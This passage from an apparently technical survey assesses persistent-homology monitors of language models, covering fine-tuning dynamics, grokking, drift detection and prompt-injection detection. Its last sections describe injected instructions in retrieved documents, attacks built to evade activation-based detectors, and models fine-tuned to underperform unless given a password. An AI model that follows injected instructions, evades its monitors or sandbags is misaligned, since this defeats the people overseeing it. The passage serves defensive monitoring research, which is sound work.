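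*Detection of Small Holes by the Scale-Invariant Robust Density-Aware Distance (RDAD) Filtration* (2022) uses a filtration whose scale changes with the number of points. It therefore draws as many points as the original sample had, although the method it adapts uses smaller subsamples.

### Repeated tests and overlapping samples

A monitor that runs many tests needs a stricter threshold for each. The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable false-alarm probability $\alpha$ by the number of tests $m$. Holm's method is less strict but gives the same overall protection. It compares the smallest p-value with $\alpha/m$, the next smallest with $\alpha/(m-1)$ and so on, and stops at the first one that exceeds its threshold.

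Correcting for more tests requires more shuffles. With 200 shuffles and an overall limit of 5%, no result can pass a Bonferroni correction for more than 10 tests. A monitor that checks H0 and H1 at five layers and 20 checkpoints runs 200 tests, so a result needs a p-value of at most 0.00025 to pass, which requires at least 3,999 shuffles per test. Both corrections also require a fixed number of tests. A monitor that runs indefinitely needs a method designed for continuous checking, like the one described in the first section.

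Overlapping subsamples can make the evidence look much stronger than it is. Suppose an operator draws 1,000 subsets of 200 prompts from the same 250 and computes a summary for each. Two subsets share 160 prompts on average, so their summaries are similar. A standard test that treats them as 1,000 independent measurements divides their spread by about 32 (the square root of 1,000), so a tiny difference can appear highly significant. The next section describes a fine-tuning study with inflated significance.

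Drawing more subsets gives a more precise average for these 250 prompts but no information about how another 250 would behave. Fay and colleagues, for example, draw 262,144 points from each group of prompts, although the whole dataset has only a little over 62,000 examples. Sliding windows cause the same problem. If a window of 500 queries moves forward 50 at a time, it shares 90% of its queries with the previous window.

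### A change-point statistic based on landscapes

Nakayama combines several of these ideas to detect the moment at which a stream of data changes. The method adds the first $M$ persistence landscapes of a diagram together and turns the total, $\Lambda_D$, into a probability density:

$$p_D(t) = \frac{\Lambda_D(t) + \theta A / S}{\int_0^S \Lambda_D(u)\, du + \theta A}$$

Here $S$ is an upper limit on all deaths, $A = MS^2/4$ is the largest area the total could have, and $\theta$ is a small number that keeps the density above zero. (The full definition has a second smoothing setting, which is zero in the experiment.) The change between two diagrams is the Jensen-Shannon distance between their densities,

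$$\Delta(D, E) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathrm{KL}(p_D \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathrm{KL}(p_E \,\|\, m)}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \int p \log_2 \frac{p}{q}$$

where $m$ is the average of the two densities. It is 0 for identical densities and can never exceed 1, so one extreme feature cannot make it arbitrarily large.

Nakayama proves that this statistic is stable, but in a weaker sense than the bottleneck distance. The bound on its change is proportional to the square root of the points' movement rather than to the movement itself. With the experiment's settings, the constant is about 57,000. Since the statistic never exceeds 1, the bound is informative only if the points move by less than about $3 \times 10^{-10}$ of $S$. In practice, the threshold has to come from the permutation test.

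The experiment used 2,632 votes from an eight-day online election in July 2023. Each vote scored 10 candidates, so it was a point in 10 dimensions. Each day's votes formed a window of 187 to 601 points, and Nakayama compared neighbouring days using $M = 3$. In H0, two of the seven comparisons had the smallest possible p-value, 0.005. In H1, the smallest p-value was 0.07.

The two H0 results pass a Bonferroni correction for seven tests, which requires a p-value below about 0.007. Counting the H1 tests as well would make 14 and lower the limit to 0.0036, which no result could reach with 200 shuffles. More shuffles would settle whether the two changes pass the stricter limit. Nakayama doesn't identify a cause for either change, so there is no independent check that the method found something real.

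The choice of $M$ has a large effect in H0. All H0 bars start at 0, so their tents fit inside one another, and the first three landscapes are the tents over the three longest finite bars. A cloud of 250 activation vectors has 249 finite bars, so the statistic would leave out 246 of them. The longest bars often belong to outliers, which may be why it helps that Nakayama first discards the most extreme 5% of the data.

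The paper also calls the statistic scale-invariant, which is true if every window and the limit $S$ grow by the same factor. If only the latest window grows while $S$ stays fixed, that window's density moves to higher thresholds and the statistic changes.

### Reducing the influence of outliers

A single distant vector can determine the bottleneck distance for a whole cloud, as an earlier section showed. The distance to a measure reduces this influence by using several neighbours at once. For any place $x$, it is the root mean square of the distances to the $k$ nearest sample points:

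$$d_k(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \lVert x - x_{(i)} \rVert^2}$$

where $x_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th nearest point. Places near a lone outlier have a high value because most of their $k$ nearest points are far away. The diagram records how the region where $d_k$ is at most $t$ changes as $t$ rises. With $k = 1$, this region is the union of balls behind the Čech filtration.

For matched clouds, a short argument shows how stable this diagram is. Take the $k$ points nearest to $x$ in the old cloud and follow them to their new positions. By the triangle inequality, the root mean square of their distances from $x$ grows by at most the root mean square of their moves. The $k$ nearest points in the new cloud can only be closer, so $d_k(x)$ grows by no more than that, and the same reasoning in reverse limits how much it can shrink. The stability theorem for functions then gives

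$$d_B \ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} m_i^2}$$

where $m_1, \dots, m_k$ are the $k$ largest moves in the cloud. If one vector moves by 30 and the rest stay still, the limit is 30 for $k = 1$ but only 6 for $k = 25$.

For two unmatched windows of equal size, we can pair the points to minimize the sum of squared distances between them. This links the bound to the Wasserstein distance between the two samples, which measures how far the whole distribution has moved. A few unusual queries in a large window change that distance much less than they change the Hausdorff distance.

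Computing $d_k$ everywhere in a 4,096-dimensional space is impossible, so practical versions change the distance matrix or the order in which points enter a Rips filtration. Damrich and colleagues describe versions that combine Euclidean distance with each point's distances to its nearest neighbours. On the circle in 50 dimensions, this method failed at a lower noise level ($\sigma$ of about 0.15) than plain Euclidean distance did. It reduces the effect of a few outliers, but in high dimensions the noise moves every point by a similar amount.

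Averaging over subsamples also limits the effect of outliers. The program draws many small subsets, computes a landscape for each and averages the landscapes. In a cloud of 250 points, a given point belongs to only 10% of the subsets of 25, so an outlier affects only that share of the landscapes.

This average is stable in terms of the average movement. A subset's landscape changes in height by at most twice the largest move in the subset, which is at most twice the sum of the moves. Averaging over all subsets of size $s$ gives

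$$\text{largest change in height} \ \le\ 2s \times \text{average move}$$

If only one vector in a 250-point cloud moves, and it moves by 30, the average move is 0.12, and the average landscape of 25-point subsets can change by at most 6. The limit for the landscape of the full cloud is 60. When all the points move by similar amounts, twice the largest move is a smaller limit than the one based on the average move, and it also applies to the average landscape.

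The average landscape differs from the landscape of the full cloud, because small subsets have wider gaps between their points. *Stochastic Convergence of Persistence Landscapes and Silhouettes* (2013) gives bootstrap confidence bands for the average but leaves the size of this difference as an open problem. A monitor can avoid the problem by using the same subset size for both clouds. For fresh inputs, the permutation test should shuffle the inputs between the two windows and draw new subsets after each shuffle, so that the p-value reflects variation between inputs as well as the choice of subsets.

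## What has persistent homology found while models are being trained?

Researchers have found clear changes in persistence diagrams at particular points in training. In language models, the diagrams change fastest early in fine-tuning. In small networks that learn modular addition, a long-lived loop appears when the network starts to generalise. But none of these researchers chose an alarm threshold and then tested it on changes they had not used to choose it.

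### A burst of change early in fine-tuning

Malhotra and colleagues fine-tuned TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters), Gemma 3 (1 billion), Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion) and Mistral (7 billion) on example answers from a public dataset of human preferences. They trained each model once to be helpful, once to be harmless and once on a mixture of both, for a total of 12 runs. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. Phi-3-mini had already been trained to follow instructions, while the other three were base models, trained only to predict text.

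The probe set had 250 prompts of each of three kinds, and the main results come from the prompts with harmful requests. The researchers saved a checkpoint every 5 steps during the first 50 training steps and computed the 2-Wasserstein distance between successive H1 diagrams, which they call the topological velocity. In Gemma, Phi-3 and Mistral, this velocity peaked by step 20, after at most 640 training examples, and then fell.

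To check that the timing was not a coincidence, they calculated the share of total movement that fell in the first third of each run, then shuffled the order of the checkpoints and recalculated. The true order gave a significantly larger share than the shuffled orders in 11 of the 12 runs, with the exception of Gemma trained to be helpful (p = 0.12).

This rules out movement spread evenly over the run but little else, because any measure that changes quickly at first and then slows down would pass the same test. The movement of the cloud's centre, its total variance and its mean pairwise distance all showed the early burst too.

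The peak came earlier in the two larger models. However, the four models differ in much more than size, and in four of the six runs with Phi-3 and Mistral, the velocity was highest at step 5, the first point measured.

### Did the diagrams change before the outputs?

The same study also measured how quickly the outputs changed, by comparing the model's next-token probabilities at successive checkpoints. The table shows the step at which each kind of change peaked, with the H1 diagrams first and the outputs second:

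| Model | Helpful | Harmless | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 15, 20 | 20, 20 | 20, 20 |
| Phi-3-mini | 10, 15 | 5, 10 | 5, 5 |
| Mistral | 5, 10 | 10, 10 | 5, 10 |

The diagrams peaked one checkpoint earlier in five runs and at the same checkpoint in four. If leads and lags were equally likely, five leads and no lags would occur one time in 32. The evidence is weaker than that because runs of the same model are not independent. One checkpoint, or 5 training steps, is also the smallest lead detectable at this spacing, and it would give an operator very little time to react.

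The steady refusal rate of 2–3% mentioned in the first section comes from the three base models. In Phi-3, the rate rose to between 8% and 40%, depending on the objective. Malhotra and colleagues measured refusals on only 60 prompts, so 2–3% is one or two refusals, and a small change would not have shown up. The base models' next-token probabilities did change, so these runs show that refusal rates are a coarse measure of behaviour. They do not show that the representations changed while behaviour stayed the same.

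### What the controls show

When Gemma was trained to be harmless, two simpler measures, the movement of the centre and the variance, had fallen to their lowest levels by about step 35, while the H1 velocity stayed elevated. Malhotra and colleagues take this as a sign of continuing reorganisation that the simpler measures do not detect.

Small random movements of the points could produce the same pattern, because they largely cancel in an average such as the cloud's centre but add up in a Wasserstein distance, as an earlier section showed. A control that moves a cloud's points at random by realistic amounts would help decide between these explanations.

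In one of the study's controls, the researchers generated Gaussian noise with no preferred direction and with the same number of points and coordinates as the activations. The noise had about 238 H1 bars, each representing a loop, so a diagram with hundreds of loops is not evidence of structure in the activations.

The noise cloud's H0 persistent entropy was about 5.07, close to the values for the fine-tuned models. The researchers computed each diagram from a subset of 160 points, which gives 159 finite H0 bars. The highest possible entropy for 159 bars is ln 159, also about 5.07, so the noise cloud's bars were almost equally long. This is expected, because high-dimensional noise makes all the distances between points similar. An entropy near this maximum can't distinguish a trained model's cloud from noise.

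### Telling the training objectives apart

Malhotra and colleagues also asked whether the diagrams show what a model is being trained to do. They reduced each diagram to the 41 summary numbers that Fay and colleagues used, and measured how far apart the three objectives were at each checkpoint. To test the early phase, they repeated the runs of TinyLlama, Gemma and Mistral with three random seeds per objective, for a total of nine runs per model. They then compared the separation between the objectives with the separation between random groupings of the nine runs.

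The objectives could not be told apart. The p-values were 0.998 for TinyLlama, 0.92 for Gemma and 0.93 for Mistral.

These values are surprisingly high. For TinyLlama, almost every random regrouping separated the runs at least as much as the true grouping did. This could happen if each objective used the same three seeds and the seed mattered more than the objective. Every true group would then contain each seed once, so the differences between seeds would cancel, while random groups would keep some of them. Shuffling the objectives only among runs with the same seed would be more sensitive and might find a difference that this test missed.

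By the end of training, runs with different objectives did seem to differ. In Gemma, a few H1 statistics were one to two standard deviations apart. But there was only one run per objective, and three runs with the same objective but different seeds might also differ. A permutation test can't rule this out, because swapping the labels of three single runs leaves the total distance between them unchanged.

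The study also shows how overlapping samples make results look more significant than they are. For each cloud, the researchers drew 64 subsets of 160 prompts from the same 250, so two subsets shared about 102 prompts on average. Treating the subsets as independent pushed the p-values far below 0.05. The researchers point this out and don't use those tests for their main conclusions.

They do use them for one exploratory result. When they replaced the last token's vector with vectors from the last 16 tokens, the number of significant differences between objectives fell from 12 of 30 to none in Phi-3, and from 10 to 1 in Mistral. This suggests that the differences are concentrated at the last token, but new runs would have to confirm it.

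### A loop that appears with generalisation

The clearest topological change comes from a much simpler task. In *Topological Signatures of Grokking*, Tang, García-Redondo and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to add numbers modulo 113, 149 or 197. Modulo 113, 100 + 20 is 7, because the count returns to 0 at 113. Networks often memorise the training examples of such a task long before they get new examples right, and the late jump in test accuracy is called grokking.

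Numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock fit naturally on a circle, so a network that has learned the rule might arrange them in a loop. The main point clouds in this study had one point per number, the vector the network assigns to it before any layer processes it. These vectors are weights, but they are also the network's first internal response to a fixed set of inputs.

The researchers first centred and normalised the point clouds. In the transformers trained modulo 197, the longest H1 bar stayed near 0.08 while the networks were memorising, then rose to between 0.20 and 0.25 as they generalised. In a simpler feed-forward network, the longest bar rose from about 0.08 to between 0.29 and 0.35. The rise also occurred with the other two moduli.

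Tang and colleagues showed that long training alone did not explain the loop by shuffling the training labels. With 20% or more of the labels shuffled, the transformer did not generalise within 60,000 steps, and the correlation between test accuracy and the diagrams largely vanished. In the deeper layers of the feed-forward network, the correlation weakened but remained when half the labels were shuffled, and disappeared when all of them were.

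The loop gave no early warning. In the transformer, test accuracy changed about 1,000 steps before the diagrams did, and in the feed-forward network the two changed at about the same time. The transformer result reverses the order in the fine-tuning study, where the diagrams had a small lead, but it fits Luo and colleagues' finding that behaviour can change well before representations do.

Other measures also changed during the transition. The local intrinsic dimension, which estimates how many directions the data vary in near each point, fell from between 20 and 25 to about 5. Frequency analysis showed the embeddings concentrating on a few repeating patterns. In *Grokking*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) saw the ring directly in two-dimensional projections of the embeddings of a 48-layer transformer trained on arithmetic modulo 97.

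The researchers knew to look for a loop because they knew the task. When Tang and colleagues trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, which have no natural circular order, the longest H1 bar grew slowly and no single loop stood out. Most changes to a language model are more like the digit task, since an operator rarely knows what shape to expect.

### An index of representational collapse

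Representational collapse is a loss of variety in a model's activations. The vectors may all become nearly the same, or they may vary mostly along a few directions. In *Monitoring Neural Training with Topology*, Kalinowski (2026) proposes a collapse index meant to rise before the model's performance falls.

The index uses homology but not persistence. The program joins each vector to its $k$ nearest neighbours, rather than raising a threshold, and fills in every group of vectors that are all joined to one another. This gives one complex per epoch (a full pass through the training data), with no births, deaths or persistence diagram, so the stability theorems for diagrams don't apply. Like the spectral distances in the previous section, the index doesn't change when the cloud grows uniformly.

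Recomputing the homology from scratch at every epoch would be slow, so the program updates only the neighbourhoods of the points that moved most. It also simplifies the complex by pairing simplices with their own faces and removing pairs that don't affect the homology. The simplices left over are called critical. The index combines the following quantities:

| Quantity | What it measures | Weight |
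|---|---|---|
| Betti terms | Fall in the number of components, loops and voids since the last epoch | 0.05 each |
| Churn | Critical simplices that appeared or disappeared, relative to the previous number | 0.30 |
| Fragility | How few edges separate a typical loop from the nearest change in the graph | 0.40 |
| Footprint | Share of the boundary matrix's columns that the update affected | 0.15 |

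Kalinowski chose the weights by intuition. The program standardises each quantity using its mean and standard deviation over the run. If these include later epochs, a live monitor could not calculate the same index, though it could use the mean and standard deviation from earlier runs.

The language-model experiments fine-tuned three text encoders for 30 epochs to score how similar two sentences are. For each setting of the method, Kalinowski compared the index with performance a few epochs later and kept the lead that gave the best correlation. A useful warning has a negative correlation, because a high index should come before low performance. The averages were:

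| Model | Correlation at layers 0, 3, 6 and 9 | Average lead in epochs |
|---|---|---|
| SBERT | −0.06, −0.47, −0.58, −0.45 | 4.4 to 5.6 |
| allMini | −0.15, −0.43, −0.26, −0.43 | 4.0 to 5.5 |
| BERT | 0.31, 0.47, 0.59, 0.58 | 2.7 to 3.2 |

For BERT, the sign is wrong at every layer. A high index tended to come before better performance, so an alarm based on it would have gone off while the model was improving. Even the best BERT setting had a correlation of only −0.31, compared with −0.91 for SBERT.

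The lead times are also weaker evidence than they seem. The search covered only positive leads, so it would return a lead even for an index with no predictive value. The longest lead in the results, 6 epochs, appears in six of the nine top settings the paper lists, which suggests that 6 was the upper limit of the search. Choosing a lead at random from 1 to 6 would give an average of 3.5 epochs, more than BERT's average at any layer.

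Kalinowski also compared the index with IsoScore, which is 1 when a cloud varies equally in every direction and approaches 0 as the variation concentrates in a few directions. The index reacted about 1.4 epochs earlier on average. But IsoScore tended to rise with the index. By the paper's definition, this means the vectors were spreading out more evenly while the rising index was taken as a warning of collapse.

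The results were weaker for models trained from scratch on knowledge graphs, which here were collections of linked, dated facts. The index did better than IsoScore in 30% of these experiments and was closely tied with it in another 40%.

### How much does homology contribute to the index?

In the language-model experiments, removing any one of the Betti terms barely changed the correlations. Removing fragility weakened them by 0.016 to 0.040, and removing churn or the footprint had smaller effects. The Betti terms are the only part of the index that counts components, loops and voids, so this suggests that the homology itself contributed little.

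The test favours that result because each Betti term has a weight of only 0.05. The effects of removing the other quantities also followed the order of their weights. A fairer test would remove all three Betti terms together, or fit the weights on some runs and evaluate the index on others.

The rest is mostly a record of how much the neighbour graph changed and where. Fragility uses sampled loops, but it measures their distance from the latest changes, not how long they last. Churn can partly reflect the program's choices, because the same complex allows many valid pairings with different critical simplices. Kalinowski did not test a much simpler measure that might give a similar signal, the share of nearest-neighbour links that change in each epoch.

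### Diagrams that compare neurons

Some researchers treat each neuron, rather than each input, as a point, and call two neurons close when their activations are strongly correlated. *Data-Efficient Neural Training with Dynamic Connectomes* (2025) builds persistence diagrams from these points and computes the distances between diagrams from successive epochs, which gives a time series of how fast a network is changing.

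In *Topological Neural Collapse*, Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto (2026) studied image classifiers late in training, when the last-layer vectors for each class normally gather around a single point. They used correlations between neurons to build a graph of neurons for each class, then compared the graphs' H0 diagrams. The spread within classes shrank by a factor of at least 300 on the standard geometric measure. But when they split the images of one class in half, the distance between the halves' diagrams grew to between 14 and 242 times its initial value.

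Both results can be right, because correlation ignores the size of a variation. Once the vectors of a class nearly coincide, the correlations between neurons may depend on tiny remaining differences, which vary from one half of the images to the other. Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto don't test this explanation.

The diagrams of different classes also moved apart, but much of that happened because neurons fell silent. Late in training, 24% to 56% of the last layer's neurons gave no output for any image of a given class. The correlations of these neurons were undefined, so the researchers set them to zero. Across pairs of classes, the difference in the number of silent neurons had a rank correlation of 0.94 to 0.99 with the distance between the diagrams. After the researchers removed the neurons most affected, the distance ended near its initial value on two of the four datasets but still rose on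 the other two. The growth within classes remained on all four.

### Following a loop from one checkpoint to the next

Comparing separate diagrams doesn't show whether a feature at one checkpoint is the same as a feature at the next. Two successive diagrams might each have a loop that lasts from 2 to 3, and the best matching would pair them at distance zero even if completely different prompts formed them.

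Zigzag persistence, which Carlsson and de Silva introduced in 2010, keeps track of the prompts. Ordinary persistence needs every complex to contain the ones before it. Complexes from successive checkpoints don't satisfy this, because some edges appear while others disappear. Zigzag persistence joins neighbouring complexes through a bridge, such as their union:

$$K_0 \ \subseteq\ K_0 \cup K_1 \ \supseteq\ K_1 \ \subseteq\ K_1 \cup K_2 \ \supseteq\ K_2$$

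The output is again a set of bars, but each bar spans a range of checkpoints instead of a range of distances.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Realizations of Capability Spaces of Large Models and Zigzag Persistent Homology*, propose this method for tracking what a model learns and forgets. In their complexes, points stand for skills and edges for tested relations between skills. An edge is present only while the model scores above a set level on it and on both of its skills. They work through an example with four checkpoints:

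| Checkpoint | Edges | Loops |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $ab$, $bc$ | 0 |
| 1 | $ab$, $bc$, $ca$ | 1 |
| 2 | $ab$, $bc$ | 0 |
| 3 | $ab$, $bc$, $cd$, $da$ | 1 |

A triangle of edges stays hollow here unless the model also passes a separate test of all three skills together. Zigzag persistence gives two bars, one at checkpoint 1 and one at checkpoint 3. If we instead kept every edge that ever appeared, the complexes would be nested and ordinary persistence would work, but the loop from checkpoint 1 would seem to last forever and we would miss the forgetting at checkpoint 2. The paper is theoretical and has no data from real models.

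The bridge can also be the intersection of two complexes. Liu and colleagues warn that the union and the intersection can disagree about whether a feature continues, and recommend reporting both. In fact, the two bridges always agree at the checkpoints themselves.

To see why, suppose that loop $z_0$ in $K_0$ and loop $z_1$ in $K_1$ become equivalent in the union, so together they are the boundary of a set of triangles there. Let $S$ be the triangles that belong to $K_0$ and $T$ the rest, which must belong to $K_1$. Then

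$$z_0 + \partial S = z_1 + \partial T$$

where $\partial$ means boundary and shared edges cancel. The left side lies in $K_0$ and the right side in $K_1$, so this cycle lies in the intersection and is equivalent to both loops. Carlsson and de Silva's diamond principle extends the argument to whole bars. The two bridges can differ only in what they show between checkpoints.

Instability is a more serious problem for a monitor. *HalluZig* (2026), which applies zigzag persistence to a model's attention weights across layers to detect false statements, relies on zigzag bars being stable under small changes. That stability doesn't extend to small movements of the points when a fixed threshold decides which edges exist. Suppose a loop lasts from checkpoint 0 to 20 and one of its edges has length 0.999999, just below a threshold of 1. If that edge grows to 1.000001 at checkpoint 10 alone, and no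 other edge closes the gap, the long bar splits into two bars about half as long. Liu and colleagues also caution that the bottleneck stability theorem does not automatically cover a zigzag over training.

The main application to language models so far tracks changes across layers instead of training checkpoints. In *Persistent Topological Features in Large Language Models*, Gardinazzi, Viswanathan and colleagues (2024) ran sets of 500 prompts through four models with 32 layers each, including Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. At every layer, they joined each prompt's last-token vector to its four nearest neighbours, then linked the resulting graphs of adjacent layers through their intersections.

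Many loops in the early layers lasted only a few layers, which means the prompts were quickly changing neighbours. Loops that formed in the middle layers lasted longest. Few new loops formed after that, and the last two or three layers rearranged the prompts again. The researchers used this pattern to choose layers to delete. They compared their method with two similarity-based methods, which chose the same layers as each other. Across 11 comparisons, models cut with the researchers' method kept more accuracy in five, the same in three and less in three.

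Gardinazzi and colleagues studied only finished models and left training for future work. With a fixed probe set, it would be straightforward to apply their method to checkpoints instead of layers. An operator could then see what share of the reference checkpoint's loops had survived without a break, which a distance between two diagrams doesn't show.

Another way to follow features is with a vineyard, the collection of paths that the points of a persistence diagram trace as one dataset gradually changes into another. *Through the Grapevine* (2025) defines a distance based on these paths and tries it on network training as a proof of concept. The paths can reveal changes that comparing only the end points would miss, such as the temporary rise of an H0 death in the earlier example of a triangle whose two longer sides exchanged lengths.

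### Predictions about unseen networks

*Topological Dynamics Under Non-Stationary Supervision* comes closest to testing a monitor on new cases. It reports on 15 small networks trained to recognise images of clothing, with five random seeds for each of three kinds of labels: correct labels, labels randomly shuffled once, and labels reshuffled every epoch. The point clouds consisted of the neurons' incoming weights, not their activations.

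A classifier then had to work out which labels a network was learning from, using only measurements from epochs 1 to 5. It trained on the networks from four seeds and made predictions for the fifth, and every seed had a turn as the unseen one. Guessing would be right a third of the time:

| Measurements | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Topological | 60.0% |
| Conventional, such as loss, weight size and distances between neurons | 66.7% |
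| Both together | 60.0% |

The gap between 60.0% and 66.7% is a single network out of 15, which is too small to show which kind of measurement is better. The classifier also probably overfit, because it had 1,090 topological features and only 12 networks to learn from. Adding topology to the conventional measurements did not improve the results. Recognising one of three known training conditions is also easier than monitoring drift, because the classifier had already seen examples of every condition.

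## What has it found when the inputs change and the model does not?

With a model's weights fixed, persistence diagrams have distinguished ordinary prompts from prompts that carry an attacker's instructions. They have also outperformed the standard statistical tests on one kind of shift in a stream of texts. In both cases the most useful measurements came from H0, which describes the spacing between points rather than loops.

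### Three shifts in a stream of texts

An embedding model turns each text into one vector and places similar texts near each other. The easiest way to notice a change in a stream of texts is to check whether the average vector, or centroid, has moved. Yang designed three shifts that make this check less useful. Subtopic reweighting changes how common each subtopic is while keeping the centroid roughly in place. Style perturbation changes how the texts are written. Geometric reorganisation rearranges the vectors while keeping the centroid exactly in place.

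Yang compared eight topological features with six classical tests, using two datasets, two embedding models and five random seeds. On geometric reorganisation, the Wasserstein distance between H0 diagrams scored 0.858, and the best classical test, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), scored 0.782. Classical tests did better on subtopic reweighting, and no method did more than moderately well on style.

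The scores are AUCs (areas under the ROC curve). A detector gives every window of texts a drift score, and its AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen window with drift gets a higher score than a randomly chosen window without drift, counting ties as half. A detector that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. The H0 distance therefore put about 14% of these pairs in the wrong order, compared with about 22% for MMD.

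Yang reports p < 0.001 for this difference. Picking the best of eight features after seeing the results slightly favours the topological side, but the p-value stays below 0.024 even when multiplied by 24 to account for eight features and three shifts. It is less certain that the result holds on other data, since five seeds on the same two datasets provide little evidence about a third.

The loss on subtopic reweighting is what the theory would suggest. With enough data, a diagram depends on where points can fall and not on how often they fall there, as an earlier section explained. MMD responds to frequencies directly. If a subtopic's share of the texts rises from $a$ to $b$ and nothing else changes, then

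$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(\text{before}, \text{after}) = (b - a)^2\; \mathrm{MMD}^2(\text{subtopic}, \text{other texts})$$

so a rise from 10% to 40% produces 9% of the value that separates the subtopic from everything else.

### What an AUC leaves out

An AUC averages over all possible thresholds, but a monitor has to use one, and usually one that gives few false alarms. *How fine a change can moments see?* shows how much this matters. In one of its experiments, the altered windows of 200 text embeddings kept the same mean and covariance as the originals. The table gives the share of altered windows that each persistence summary detected when the threshold allowed false alarms on 5% or 1% of the normal windows:

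| Summary | AUC | Detected at 5% | Detected at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total persistence | 0.99 | 94% | 75% |
| Persistent entropy | 0.88 | 71% | 42% |
| Bottleneck distance to a reference | 0.81 | 55% | 28% |
| First landscape | 0.75 | 6% | 0% |

The bottom two AUCs are close, but at the 5% setting the bottleneck distance detected nine times as many altered windows as the landscape did. A monitor with an AUC of 0.858 could therefore be usable or poor.

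### How strong was the MMD baseline?

MMD compares the similarity of points within each window to the similarity of points across the two windows. It usually measures similarity with a Gaussian, or RBF, kernel:

$$k(x, y) = e^{-\lVert x - y \rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2}$$

This is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how quickly it falls. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, a widely used comparison of shift detectors for images, estimate the squared MMD as

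$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(x, x')} + \overline{k(y, y')} - 2\, \overline{k(x, y)}$$

where the bars mean averages over pairs of different points, $x$ and $x'$ come from one window, and $y$ and $y'$ come from the other. If the average similarity is 0.6 within each window and 0.5 between them, the result is 0.2.

With unlimited data, MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so in principle it can detect a shift that doesn't change the mean or covariance. Yang's result concerns how well it detects such shifts with windows of limited size.

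The bandwidth $\sigma$ largely determines how small a change MMD can detect. Take two vectors that move from 0.1 apart to 0.2 apart. With $\sigma = 1$, their similarity falls from 0.995 to 0.980, a change easily lost among thousands of other pairs. With $\sigma = 0.1$, it falls from 0.607 to 0.135. Rabanser and colleagues set the bandwidth from the median distance between points, the usual default. In *How fine a change can moments see?*, MMD with the median bandwidth had an AUC of only 0.60 on the altered windows, but reached 1.00 once the bandwidth was a quarter of the median or less.

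If Yang's MMD test used the default bandwidth, that choice may explain part of the gap between 0.782 and 0.858. The paper on moments proposes a bandwidth about equal to the size of the change. In 26 estimates, the best bandwidth was typically 1.12 times that size, though the ratio ranged from 0.65 to 4.07. An operator seldom knows the size of a change in advance, but can run MMD at several bandwidths at once. The H0 distance is convenient because it needs no bandwidth.

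Computing time is not a serious obstacle for either method. Yang's topological features took 37 to 45 milliseconds per window to compute. In the other study, which used smaller problems and different hardware, a persistence diagram took 4.6 milliseconds and MMD took 1.0.

### Ordinary and injected prompts

Fay and colleagues studied a more drastic change of input inside the language model itself. Their main data came from Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, who paired a user's request with a retrieved document, such as a web page. In some cases the document was clean. In others it contained an instruction that the user had not given, which is known as indirect prompt injection. (The "drift" in that title is a model's departure from the user's task during one conversation, so it is neither representational drift nor input shift.)

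Fay and colleagues analysed six models, from the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3-mini to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. They reduced each cloud's H0 and H1 diagrams to 41 numbers. Thirty-five of these are the mean, standard deviation, minimum, maximum, median and two quartiles of the H0 deaths and of the H1 births, deaths, bar lengths and birth-to-death ratios. The other six are the total persistence, number of bars and persistent entropy for H0 and for H1.

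The injected prompts produced later H0 deaths, fewer loops and longer-lived loops, a pattern that Fay and colleagues call topological compression. The name is a little misleading, because later H0 deaths mean that neighbouring points are farther apart. It refers to the smaller number of features. In Mistral 7B, the average differences in H1, injected minus ordinary, were:

| Layer | Birth | Length of bar | Number of loops |
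|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.0004 | 0.0000 | −4 |
| 8 | +0.029 | +0.0002 | −119 |
| 16 | +0.238 | +0.0047 | −155 |
| 24 | +0.569 | +0.0120 | −154 |
| 32 | +14.7 | +0.318 | −166 |

Uniform growth could explain much of this, since it lengthens every bar and delays every birth in H1. But it doesn't change the number of loops, so the drop in that number is the best evidence that the shape changed as well.

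The number of loops is the least consistent part of the pattern. In Phi-3-mini, the injected prompts had fewer loops up to layer 24 but about 136 more at layer 32. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the direction of the difference varied from layer to layer with no clear trend. Loop lifetimes also had an exception in Mixtral, where the injected loops were shorter-lived at layer 32. Only the later H0 deaths held for all six models without a noted exception.

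### Attack or variety?

The wider gaps may reflect the variety of the injected instructions more than the fact that they were attacks. The instructions came from several collections, including programming tasks, harmful questions and long jailbreak prompts. Adding such varied material to otherwise similar documents could spread out the last-token vectors even if the model treated all of it as ordinary text.

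As a control for their own detector, which works on single prompts, Abdelnabi and colleagues compared injected questions with the same questions rephrased as a natural part of the document, for instance as something the reader might be wondering. In Phi-3-mini, the detector's AUC was 0.577 at an early layer (layer 7) and at least 0.989 at three later layers. The later layers therefore carried information about whether the model was being given an instruction, beyond the topic of the question. The same control would show whether the persistence diagrams also respond to the presence of an instruction.

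Fay and colleagues also tried a small set of attacks from a public competition, some of which were designed to evade activation-based detectors. The attack cloud had 4 loops and the clean cloud had 12. But the attack cloud had 50 points and the clean cloud had 64, and smaller samples tend to have fewer loops and wider gaps. The median H0 death rose from 56.1 to 58.9, while the mean fell from 55.4 to 51.7. Fay and colleagues attribute the fall to a few points that merged very early. The fall is still awkward because the mean H0 death was the leading feature in their main analysis.

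In a separate experiment, they fine-tuned two models to underperform unless the prompt contained a password, then compared prompts with and without it. The 41 numbers again separated the two conditions, but the direction of the H0 effect differed between layers. They finished fine-tuning before collecting either cloud, so this experiment also compares inputs to an unchanged model.

### Whole clouds and single prompts

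A logistic regression (a simple linear classifier) trained on the topological summaries told ordinary from injected clouds with 100% accuracy in every model and layer tested. Fay and colleagues set this beside linear classifiers trained directly on activations from Mistral 7B:

| Layer | Linear discriminant | Support vector machine | Logistic regression | Topological summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
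| 1 | 99.5% | 88.8% | 87.0% | 100% |
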